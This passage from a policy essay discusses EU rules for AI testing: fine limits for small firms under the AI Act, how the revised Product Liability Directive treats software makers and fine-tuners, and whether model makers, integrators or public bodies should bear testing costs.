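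- Their fines have a lower maximum. The usual limit for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small firm it is whichever is lower. A recruiter with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

None of this relief reduces the testing required. The amended Article 17 lets a small provider scale its procedures to its size but still requires the same level of protection. This is right in principle, because a small firm's mistake harms an applicant as much as a large firm's. The same requirement means the relief does little to reduce the largest burden, the hours that skilled people spend writing and grading test cases.

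### Liability for harm

The revised Product Liability Directive gives organisations another reason to test. It covers software and, according to a European Parliament summary, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

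The Directive's introduction, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats software developers as manufacturers, including those the AI Act calls providers of AI systems. The definition of a manufacturer quoted by DataGuidance also covers anyone who puts their name on a product or develops one for their own use. A clinic that builds an assistant for its own staff could therefore count as one.

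The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist shares a fine-tuned medical model and a company builds it into a product that injures a patient, the patient would probably have a claim under the Directive against the company but not against the hobbyist.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable, because they count as the manufacturer of the modified version. In most cases, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The rule depends on risk, not computation, so the same fine-tuning could fall 300,000 times below the AI Act's threshold and still make the developer liable for a patient's injury.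 How courts will apply the rule to language models is unknown.

The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* explains that a manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect that arises after a sale if it was caused by an update, or a missing update, within the manufacturer's control. A company that installs a local assistant for a clinic and keeps responsibility for updates would therefore need to follow new releases and test them.

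The Directive covers death, physical injury, recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by a wrong dose could claim under it, but a rejected job applicant or a tenant who lost money through bad advice would need to rely on other laws.

Test records can matter in court, although careful testing is not a defence in itself. A judge can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A clinic that kept its test results, including the exact build tested and the model's replies, could at least show what it knew.

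### Who should do the testing?

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. For small models, the testing duty falls almost entirely on the integrator, the company that builds a high-risk system. This company may have ten employees and no AI specialist.

Some people want model makers to do more. In April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 other researchers and organisations argued that makers of general-purpose models shouldn't be able to use a standard disclaimer to avoid responsibility. Article 25 now lets sellers of AI systems do something close to that. Similarly, SentinelOne has called for monitoring after release, and Rachel Adams has called for laboratories to anticipate foreseeable harms. A maker knows the training data, can retrain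 the model and can test once on behalf of everyone who downloads it. But it doesn't know what they will use the model for, and heavy duties might discourage universities and small companies from releasing models.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy took nearly the opposite view in a joint paper of November 2023. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct, because they saw the risk as coming from the application. Benchmark evidence supports their reasoning, since a model's score poorly predicts how a finished product behaves. But a charity that finds a fault in the model's weights usually can't repair it, and hundreds of charities may each spend days finding the same fault.

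Singapore's government has gone furthest in paying for shared testing. Nicolas Miailhe's complaint about the cost of testing supports this approach, although his company sells tests and would benefit from subsidies. Public testers can also be independent of both the maker and the buyer. But they have limited capacity, which has kept Singapore's programme small and will probably limit the EU's sandboxes too.

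The case for testing by makers is strongest when every user needs the same question answered. If 1,000 organisations each spend ten hours comparing the same Q4_K_M build with its original, they use 10,000 hours on something the maker could check in a few days and publish. Builders are best placed to test questions about a particular product, such as whether a ranking tool treats disabled applicants fairly, because no maker can answer these in advance. Public money would help most if it funded tests that many small organisations need and none can afford alone, such as a set of housing-law cases in Polish.

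The EU could get makers to publish safety results for the compressed builds they distribute with a small change to Article 53. The open-source exemption already depends on publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use, and lawmakers could add these results to the conditions. The change wouldn't cover the independent developers who compress and fine-tune other people's models, because almost all of them fall below the one-third threshold. The clinic would still have to run its own comparison before using one of their models.
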